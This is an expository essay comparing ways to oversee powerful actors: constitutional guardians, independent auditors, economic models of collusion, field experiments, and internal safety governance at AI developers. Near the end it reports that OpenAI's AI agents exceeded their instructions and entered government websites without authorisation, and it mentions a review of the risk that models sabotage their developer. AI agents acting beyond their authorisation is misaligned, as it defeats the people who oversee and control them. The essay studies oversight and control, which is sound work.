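Kelsen also held that nobody should judge their own case. The president and ministers were among those most likely to break the constitution, above all through emergency decrees, yet Schmitt would have let the president rule on his own acts. Constant's king, by contrast, was meant to stay out of government. Kelsen also doubted that being elected makes anyone neutral, since parties fight elections. He argued that a court brings the conflict of interests into view because the two sides argue openly, whereas a president who claims to speak for a united people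 conceals it.

Kelsen conceded part of Schmitt's case, that judges gain too much power if a constitution tells them to enforce vague ideals such as justice. He therefore wanted the constitution's terms to be precise.

Both guardians failed in the 1930s. In 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler as chancellor and signed the emergency decree that suspended basic rights. That same year, Austria's government used a decree to disable the constitutional court. Kelsen had lost his seat on the court in 1930, after an amendment ended the judges' terms. Hindenburg's conduct bears out Kelsen's warning about a guardian with executive power. The Austrian case shows that a court cannot restrain a government that can replace or silence the judges. After 1945 many countries still preferred Kelsen's model, and West Germany's constitutional court, which opened in 1951, became the best-known example.

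### Guarantor institutions

A court waits for someone to bring a case. It is badly placed to run an election or check a ministry's accounts, which take specialist staff and constant attention. Many constitutions now give such work to separate bodies, which scholars call guarantor institutions or a fourth branch of government. These include electoral commissions, which run or supervise elections; auditors general, who examine government spending; and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against officials. Sweden has had a parliamentary ombudsman since 1809.

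Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor, gave an early version of the theory in *The New Separation of Powers* (2000). He proposed an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption, because politicians who profit from corruption will not investigate it. He expected them to retaliate against an effective investigator, so he wanted the constitution to guarantee the branch a minimum share of public revenue and its staff high salaries.

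Mark Tushnet's *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) starts from the failure of Madison's design under party government. Tushnet adds that politicians of every party have a conflict of interest on some questions, such as how to draw their own electoral districts. He also warns that parties can use anti-corruption bodies against each other.

Tarunabh Khaitan's *Guarantor Institutions* (2021) gives a tighter definition. Some constitutional rules do not enforce themselves, because powerful people have the motive and the means to frustrate them. A guarantor institution is a body built to give one such rule a credible and lasting guarantee, which requires expertise, independence, accountability and adequate powers. Limiting each body to one rule also partly answers Thibaudeau's objection, because an electoral commission that oversteps its role can do serious harm but cannot take over the state as Sieyès's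 jury might have.

Under the theory, much depends on how the overseer is designed. Five features are supposed to keep it independent, each by protecting it against a different form of pressure.

- *Appointment.* The people under scrutiny should not be able to choose the overseer alone. In 2023 India's Supreme Court put the chief justice on the panel that selects election commissioners until parliament passed a law on the subject. Parliament's law replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister, which gave the government two of the three votes.
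- *Tenure.* A long, fixed term with no renewal removes both the fear of dismissal and the hope of reappointment. It does nothing about the hope of a good job afterwards.
- *Budget.* A government that cannot dismiss an overseer may still starve it of funds, which is why Ackerman wanted a guaranteed minimum.
- *Access.* The overseer needs a legal right to documents and witnesses, because an overseer that relies on cooperation sees what the other side wants to show.
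- *Publication.* If the overseer can publish its findings itself, the people it criticises cannot bury them.

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits central government, has most of these protections. American inspectors general have good access but weaker tenure.

| Feature | British Comptroller and Auditor General | American inspector general of a large department |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The prime minister proposes a candidate with the agreement of the MP who chairs the public accounts committee, and the House of Commons votes | The president nominates and the Senate confirms |
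| Tenure | One ten-year term; removal takes a vote of both houses | No fixed term; the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before a dismissal |
| Budget | A commission of MPs examines the office's budget | Congress sets it, usually as a separate item |
| Access | Legal right to departments' documents | Legal right to the department's records |
| Publication | Reports to the House of Commons | Reports to Congress and publishes most findings |

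Office-holders with the same legal protection can perform differently. In 2014 South Africa's Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home, and told him to repay part of it. Parliament sided with Zuma. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that her orders bound him unless a court set them aside, and he paid. Her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, had the same powers and legal protection, but courts overturned several of her reports, and parliament removed her for misconduct and incompetence in 2023. Madonsela's success also depended on a court willing to back her.

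### How the American protections held up

The United States has recently tested two kinds of tenure protection. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in January 2025 had the weaker kind, a law that only delays a dismissal. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, the dismissals covered all but two of the inspectors general in cabinet departments, and each person dismissed received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

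Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Her reasoning shows how weak the protection is. Even if she reinstated them, the president could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them 30 days later, and she did not consider losing 30 days' work irreparable harm.

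By then the president had nominated replacements for several of the posts, including a former Republican congressman as inspector general of the Department of Labor. The lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, continues, and the plaintiffs' demands include back pay. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for the steps leading to summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

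The notice period was meant to give Congress time to object, so its value depended on Congress's willingness to defend the inspectors general. In 2025 the president's party controlled both houses. An outside guardian can therefore have the same problem that Levinson and Pildes found in Madison's checks.

Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had stronger protection. Five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection.

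On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution places executive power in one president, whom the voters can hold responsible. In his view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, and they do so only if the president can dismiss them. He quoted Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent in practice, since officials the president cannot control often become more subservient to Congress.

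This is a serious argument against outside guardians of any kind. If nobody can dismiss a guardian, voters have no way to correct it when it uses public power badly. The three dissenting justices answered that the constitution has no specific provision on removal, that the historical evidence is mixed, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also predicted chaos, because the majority left so many questions open.

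The ruling decided only the commission's case. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Court counted it as executive power when an agency writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases internally or sues in the name of the United States. A federal AI regulator with these powers would probably fall under the same rule.

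The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history, whereas *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was five to four and that Cook keeps her post while the litigation continues.

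*Slaughter* makes it hard to give an American overseer both enforcement powers and independence from the president. A body that only investigates and reports may be easier to shield from presidential control. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that this official could not carry out budget cuts, because Congress can remove the official.

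Congress still has ways to limit a president's influence over an agency that enforces the law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a quorum for a commission to act, so that the Senate could halt the commission by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require a supermajority, which on most commissions would mean that at least one member from the other party had to agree. These mutual checks inside the agency can stop a commission from doing what the president wants, but they cannot make it investigate something the president does not want investigated.

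## What economic models and field experiments show

The constitutional arguments rest mostly on single cases, such as Pennsylvania's censors or one president's veto, and nobody can tell what would have happened under a different design. Economists have studied the same problem by building simplified models of when an overseer gains by keeping quiet, and by running experiments that compare hundreds of factories or villages under different rules.

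### Tirole's model of collusion

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Jean Tirole studied a hierarchy with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal, who cannot see the agent's effort. In one of his examples, the principal is a shareholder, the supervisor is a manager and the agent is a worker. In another, they are the economics profession, a thesis adviser and a doctoral student.

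In his main illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the owner, who sees only that a delivery has arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner need only pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the report.

The result changes if the worker and the engineer can make secret deals. The worker earns less when the engineer reports more faults, so the worker will pay for a lower count, and an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole finds that if the owner learns nothing else about the quality of the parts, the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The engineer is more useful if the owner later observes an outcome that depends on quality, because the owner can then tie the engineer's pay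 to it.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers, so managers learned little from them about the workshops. The foremen needed no bribes to do this because they had to get along with the same workers every day.

### What honesty costs

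Favours and secret payments usually lose some of their value in the transfer. In *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, Tirole (1992) assumed such losses, which makes it possible to calculate how much someone must be paid to stay honest.

Suppose the agent gains 100 if a problem stays hidden, and 80 percent of any bribe reaches the supervisor. The agent will pay up to 100 for silence, so the supervisor can receive up to 80. To get an honest report, the principal must therefore offer the supervisor more than 80 for each problem the supervisor finds and proves. If one inspection in ten uncovers a problem, this costs the principal a little over 8 per inspection on average.

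The reward can also be too large. If it is above 125, the supervisor can afford to pay the agent to create a problem, because a secret payment of 125 gives the agent 100, enough to cover the loss from exposure. If secret payments lost no value, the lower and upper limits on the reward would both be 100, and no reward would be safe. Tirole's engineer is useless for much the same reason, since the engineer and the worker can share their joint pay without loss.

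If a second supervisor sees the same problem and can also report it, the agent has to silence both, because one report is enough to expose the problem. If each supervisor would earn 40 for a report, each must receive a bribe worth 40, which costs the agent 50. The two bribes use up the agent's gain of 100, so the agent can't afford to silence them if the reward is above 40 each.

If the principal pays both supervisors, the total cost is still just over 80. The principal saves money only if it pays for just the first report. Each supervisor could still claim the full reward by reporting first, so the agent has to match that reward for both supervisors, while the principal pays it only once.

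This saving disappears if the two supervisors can bargain jointly with the agent. They share one reward for a report, and the agent can deliver up to 80 to the pair, so the reward must again exceed 80.

| Arrangement | Each reward must exceed | Principal pays in total, just over |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 80 | 80 |
| Two supervisors, both reports paid | 40 | 80 |
| Two supervisors who bargain separately, first report paid | 40 | 40 |
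| Two supervisors who bargain together, first report paid | 80 | 80 |

The example shows what it costs to prevent the collusion that defeats Hurwicz's circle of guards. Mutual checks reduce the reward needed to keep supervisors honest, as long as the supervisors cannot strike a joint bargain, a condition that also matters when AI systems check one another. Both supervisors must also find the problem. If only one does, and the agent knows it, the agent can spend the whole 100 on bribing that supervisor, and a reward of 40 is too small to prevent this.

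The principal can also make collusion harder. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions form, and uses this to explain why organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts. If rotation cut the share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor from 80 to 50 percent, a reward worth just over half the bribe would be enough to prevent collusion. But a supervisor who moves often knows less about the people they supervise.

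The 80 percent figure is a simplification. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives the losses from the parties' dislike of risk and finds that they vary with the stakes, so one figure may not hold for both small and large favours. The agent may also pay the supervisor to stop looking, which leaves no finding to suppress. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) shows that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Where a proper inspection takes weeks of skilled work, a reward for findings may not be enough to make the supervisor look.

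### Dividing the regulator

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assumed that regulators serve themselves rather than the public, and asked whether several regulators would be safer than one. They found that dividing tasks and the means of gathering information among regulators can protect against capture because each regulator then has less discretion.

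A regulator who sees only part of the evidence does not know how much their silence is worth to the firm. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 100 to the firm if the other regulator has found nothing, and 40 if the other regulator has found something related. A single regulator who sees everything would know when to ask for 100. A regulator who sees only one part, and wants to be sure the firm accepts, can ask for no more than 40. If the regulator receives only 80 percent of a bribe's value, a bribe of 40 is worth 32 to them, so a reward just above 32 for reporting the fault keeps them honest.

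Laffont and Martimort state that the result holds as long as the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator could instead take a risk by demanding 100 and reporting the fault if the firm refused. Only a reward above 80 would prevent that.

A regulated firm usually knows its own costs better than the regulator does, so it can keep some extra profit. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) finds that two regulators reduce this profit further than one would, but also make the economy less efficient. Each regulator tries to reduce the firm's profit without allowing for the other's demands, so together they can discourage activity that is worth more than it costs. Martimort attributes divided regulation to governments' limited ability to commit to a policy.

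These models predict when collusion would be profitable, but they contain no evidence on how often real overseers collude or how they respond to better incentives. A group of economists measured both in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, even though an auditor can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for false reports. The same conflict can arise between AI developers and their evaluators.

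Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, enough to cover a proper audit.
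- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The old system produced largely false reports. Plants that stayed in it paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the researchers had the colleges repeat the measurements, 59 percent of readings exceeded the limit. Auditors placed 73 percent of their readings just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeated readings.

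Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit, though some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked for plants in both halves of the experiment at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules changed their incentives, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, since accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where they expected the regulator to act. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under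 10 percent of cases where the excess was small.

The experiment is strong evidence that an overseer's independence affects its honesty. Auditors under the old system worked for separate firms, but they did not meet the definition of external oversight because the plants chose and paid them. The new rules made them external and added a second checker, so the result supports a combination of independence and rechecking. The researchers introduced all the changes together and could not measure each one separately, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

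Tirole's model suggests that the bonus was too small to work alone. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was about $350, and a plant at risk of losing its electricity would presumably pay more than that for a false report. The rechecks and the threat of losing a certificate probably accounted for much of the effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

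The rechecks depended on measurement. A college could test for the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within two weeks, so a large gap between the readings pointed to a false report. No comparable measure exists for how dangerous an AI model is. Two honest evaluators may disagree because they chose different tests, so a regulator could not treat their disagreement as proof of dishonesty. Rechecks could still establish narrower facts, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether another team gets the same results.

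### Road building in Indonesia

The Gujarat experiment compared better and worse forms of outside audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in Indonesia that compared outside audits with scrutiny by local people on village road projects. The sample covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such experiments.

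To detect theft, Olken had engineers independently estimate what each road should have cost, based on its materials and labour. He treated the difference between their estimates and the villages' official accounts as missing money. In some villages, the government announced before building began that it would audit the project, raising the chance of an audit from the usual 4 percent to 100 percent. In others, Olken encouraged more villagers to help monitor the project.

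The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Greater participation had little effect on average. An earlier version of the paper, Olken (2005), reports that participation reduced only missing wages and that the audits saved more than they cost.

The wage result fits Madison's requirement that those who resist an abuse have a personal motive. Workers lose money when an official keeps their wages, and they can easily tell. If an official buys too little gravel, the whole village shares the loss, and each resident can hope that someone else will complain, which economists call free riding. Olken finds that participation reduced missing spending only where free riding was limited and local elites had not taken control of the process.

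Villagers are an imperfect stand-in for insiders who check one another. They belong to the same community as the officials and can expose them, but they do not hold offices that let them block a payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether insiders will speak up than about vetoes or divided responsibilities. It provides good evidence that a group with access to the facts may stay silent if no member has much to gain from speaking.

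In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later reanalyzed Olken's experiment to test whether audits had discouraged villagers from watching. They found that encouraging participation had a large effect on missing spending in villages without an audit, but no effect where the government also carried one out. People may see less reason to watch when they believe a competent outsider is already doing so.

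If this finding is right, the villagers' check worked when they had to rely on it, even though Olken's average effect was small. The finding also limits Metzger's argument that insiders' information and outsiders' protection strengthen each other. The Indonesian audit did not depend on the villagers' reports or give them new protection, so it could replace their efforts. An outside overseer who relies on reports from staff has more reason to preserve internal scrutiny.

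Olken could detect a difference of eight percentage points because hundreds of villages were building similar roads at about the same time. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they differ in size, products and internal organisation. If one had an outside auditor and another relied on internal checks, a difference in their safety records might have many other causes. Researchers could more easily run such experiments inside a company, by assigning different forms of review to hundreds of similar decisions or software changes.

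### Peer review and inspection of American audit firms

Corporate auditing in the United States offers a more direct comparison, because it moved from mutual checks to an outside inspector. For about 25 years before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another, and each firm could choose its reviewer. In its last review of Arthur Andersen, Deloitte gave the firm a clean report, which became public in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

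Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members, and a levy on listed companies provides most of the board's money. As Duflo and colleagues describe, the board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the commission had testified in favour of this.

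Some research suggests that peer review worked better than its reputation implies. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, so clients probably thought the reviews had some value. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no similar response to the new board's reports. Those reports give no overall grade, and the board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

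Other studies find that inspection improved the audits themselves. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the American board inspect them and some in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once inspections had started, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

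DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that those who left tended to do poorer work. This suggests that the Act also worked by driving out weak firms, while leaving small companies with less choice of auditor.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hilary, Lennox and Pittman tested whether a published verdict helped clients tell good auditors from bad. Lamoreaux and Gipper's team tested whether inspection changed auditors' work or investors' trust in the accounts. An outside inspector can improve audits while telling the public less about them than peer reviewers did.

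Comparisons of years before and after 2002 are also hard to interpret, because the same law increased criminal penalties and limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Lamoreaux's comparison between countries largely avoids this problem, though countries that admitted the inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refused.

The outside inspector was also open to capture. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and had revised their files in advance. According to the commission, the leaks came from former board employees who had joined KPMG and from a board employee who was seeking a job there. The Gujarat rechecks were also unannounced, so a similar leak would have ruined them.

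Regular inspection gives the overseer leverage over an audit firm. The board returns year after year, examines many similarly structured audits, and can check whether a firm has corrected an earlier fault. A firm that cheats risks losing many years of future fees. AI developers also release models regularly, so an inspector could return to check how they test models, restrict access and respond to incidents. But a new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked, so a good record on past releases is weaker evidence about the next one. Repeated inspection also corrects faults after they appear, so it helps little if the first serious failure does irreversible harm.

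## Checks inside the company that builds the AI

To prevent an irreversible failure, somebody has to be able to stop a model before its release. The developer's staff are usually the first to see what a new model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up internal bodies to review what those staff find.

### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks such abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

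Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Safety staff run automated tests and put the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed the High threshold, the group receives a second report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards.

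The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. This person can reject the group's advice or decide without it, since the group cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year and may hope for reappointment.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, formed in May 2024, oversees the company's executives. It can review their decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member at first but left in September 2024.

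Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release does not need the committee's prior approval, so it goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If OpenAI needed that approval, directors with doubts could withhold it. The committee also depends heavily on what executives tell it, and it can demand more information only if it knows what to ask for.

The Safety Advisory Group cannot block anything, but OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. An executive who overrules the group therefore leaves evidence that the board, or later a court, could read.

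The process also depends on the staff who run the tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that it had research leaders for each area of risk, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). In both accounts, the staff who run the tests work for the executives who decide whether to release the model.

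### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, also ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Under the version in force until February 2026, staff reported their test results to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two made the final decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

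The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's appointees now hold a majority on the board. The trust therefore has indirect power over releases. It cannot block a model, but the directors it chooses can replace the chief executive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission against profit. This gives them a legal defense if shareholders object to a costly delay.

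Trustees serve for only one year, like the members of OpenAI's advisory group, but the trustees choose their own successors. This comes closer to Madison's requirement that each body have a will of its own. Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless criticise the trust's secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and outsiders poorly understand the shareholders' powers to override it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the trustees learn about a model before its release.

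### What an internal auditor would add

A board that hears mainly from executives needs its own source of information, and Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit. They find little evidence that anyone checks whether frontier developers' internal controls work across the whole company, since outside experts have mostly tested particular models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires a developer to make someone responsible for assessing how it manages severe risks and reporting the results to its board.

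An internal audit could examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and its findings soon go out of date. An audit of the surrounding systems might examine access controls and logs to check whether staff would notice and contain a misbehaving model.

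A governance audit would examine whether the right people made a decision with the right information. At OpenAI, it could establish whether the Safety Advisory Group saw all the relevant test results and how often executives overruled it. Such audits are cheap and their findings stay valid longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident procedures, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and hackers exploited it.

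Internal auditors report to the board, which approves their work plan. Under professional standards, they should have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. Without interviews and incident records, an auditor can confirm that a company has sensible rules but not that anyone follows them.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are among the secrets most worth protecting, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and temporary, monitored access for auditors. If a developer still refuses access, they want the auditor to state that the audit provides only limited assurance.

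A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Internal auditors know the company and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company, but the public may not trust a company to audit itself. Auditors recruited from the safety team may also have to judge controls they designed, unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm brings experience from other companies, but it knows less about the developer's technology and may hope to sell the developer consulting services.

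Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They give the example of METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR partly dependent on the company it was reviewing.

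Another difficulty is that companies usually audit their riskiest areas only once a year, while major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or unexpected change. Software could also check logs continuously, but someone would need to check that it works properly.

Internal auditors can tell a board what is wrong but cannot make it act. In Gujarat, honest pollution reports mainly changed the behavior of factories that the regulator was likely to punish. For audits to change what an AI company does, its board would likewise have to be willing to delay a product.

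### Should AI companies copy Meta's Oversight Board?

A company can also create and fund a body that it does not direct. Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to rule on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must obey the board's rulings on whether a post stays up, and must respond publicly to its broader recommendations, though it can reject them.

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the board, argue that AI companies should create similar bodies. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company should be able to remove them only for cause. The company should not be able to withdraw the body's funding, and the body should publish its decisions with reasons. It should judge the company by standards the company cannot change for its own convenience. These could come from international human rights law or from the company's own published commitments.

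In support, they report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part. They admit that the board is far from perfect and that content moderation differs from AI governance.

The count does not show how much the board restrains Meta, because a company can accept many minor recommendations and still refuse the most burdensome ones. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but could not stop them because its binding power covers only individual posts.

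This kind of board would also need major changes to work for AI. Users know when Meta deletes their posts and can appeal, but an unreleased AI model has no users to complain. An AI oversight board would therefore need the right to open its own inquiries and see internal test results. It would also have to rule before release, perhaps within days, because Meta can restore a deleted post but a developer may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model. Finally, human rights law has well-developed rules on speech, but no comparable rules settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

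These bodies differ mainly in who appoints them and whether they can stop a decision.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Test results and reports on safeguards | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | What executives report, plus anything it requests | A release, until safety concerns are resolved |
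| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, under the policy before February 2026 | The company | Test results and reports on safeguards | Shared the release decision with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Largely unknown to the public | No release directly; it chooses a majority of directors |
| An internal auditor, as Gomez and colleagues propose | The company, with a reporting line to the board | In principle, all records, systems and staff | Nothing; it reports to the board |
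| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and its first co-chairs at the start; later the board itself has a leading role | The disputed post and what Meta provides | Meta's decisions on individual posts |

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's internal checks led it to pause some of its work in 2026. In August, after testing its Astra model, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Later that month, the company said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development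 over safety.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It then shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, he said, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

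The shelved release is the best evidence that internal checks can work. Staff with access to an unreleased model found a problem, and the company held back the product. An outside regulator without that access could not have known about the problem. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny when it made the decision, so the case does not show that the same checks would work without that scrutiny.

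The August pause is harder to interpret because it followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

The episode also shows how much discretion OpenAI kept. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development. The two may be compatible, since OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. But OpenAI itself judged whether the rule applied and what it required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the rule. This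 was not a sudden change of plan, since the 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

The public seldom hears about staff objections that a company overrules, though it usually hears about the releases a company stops. One overruled objection became public in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress, which cites the New York Times. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

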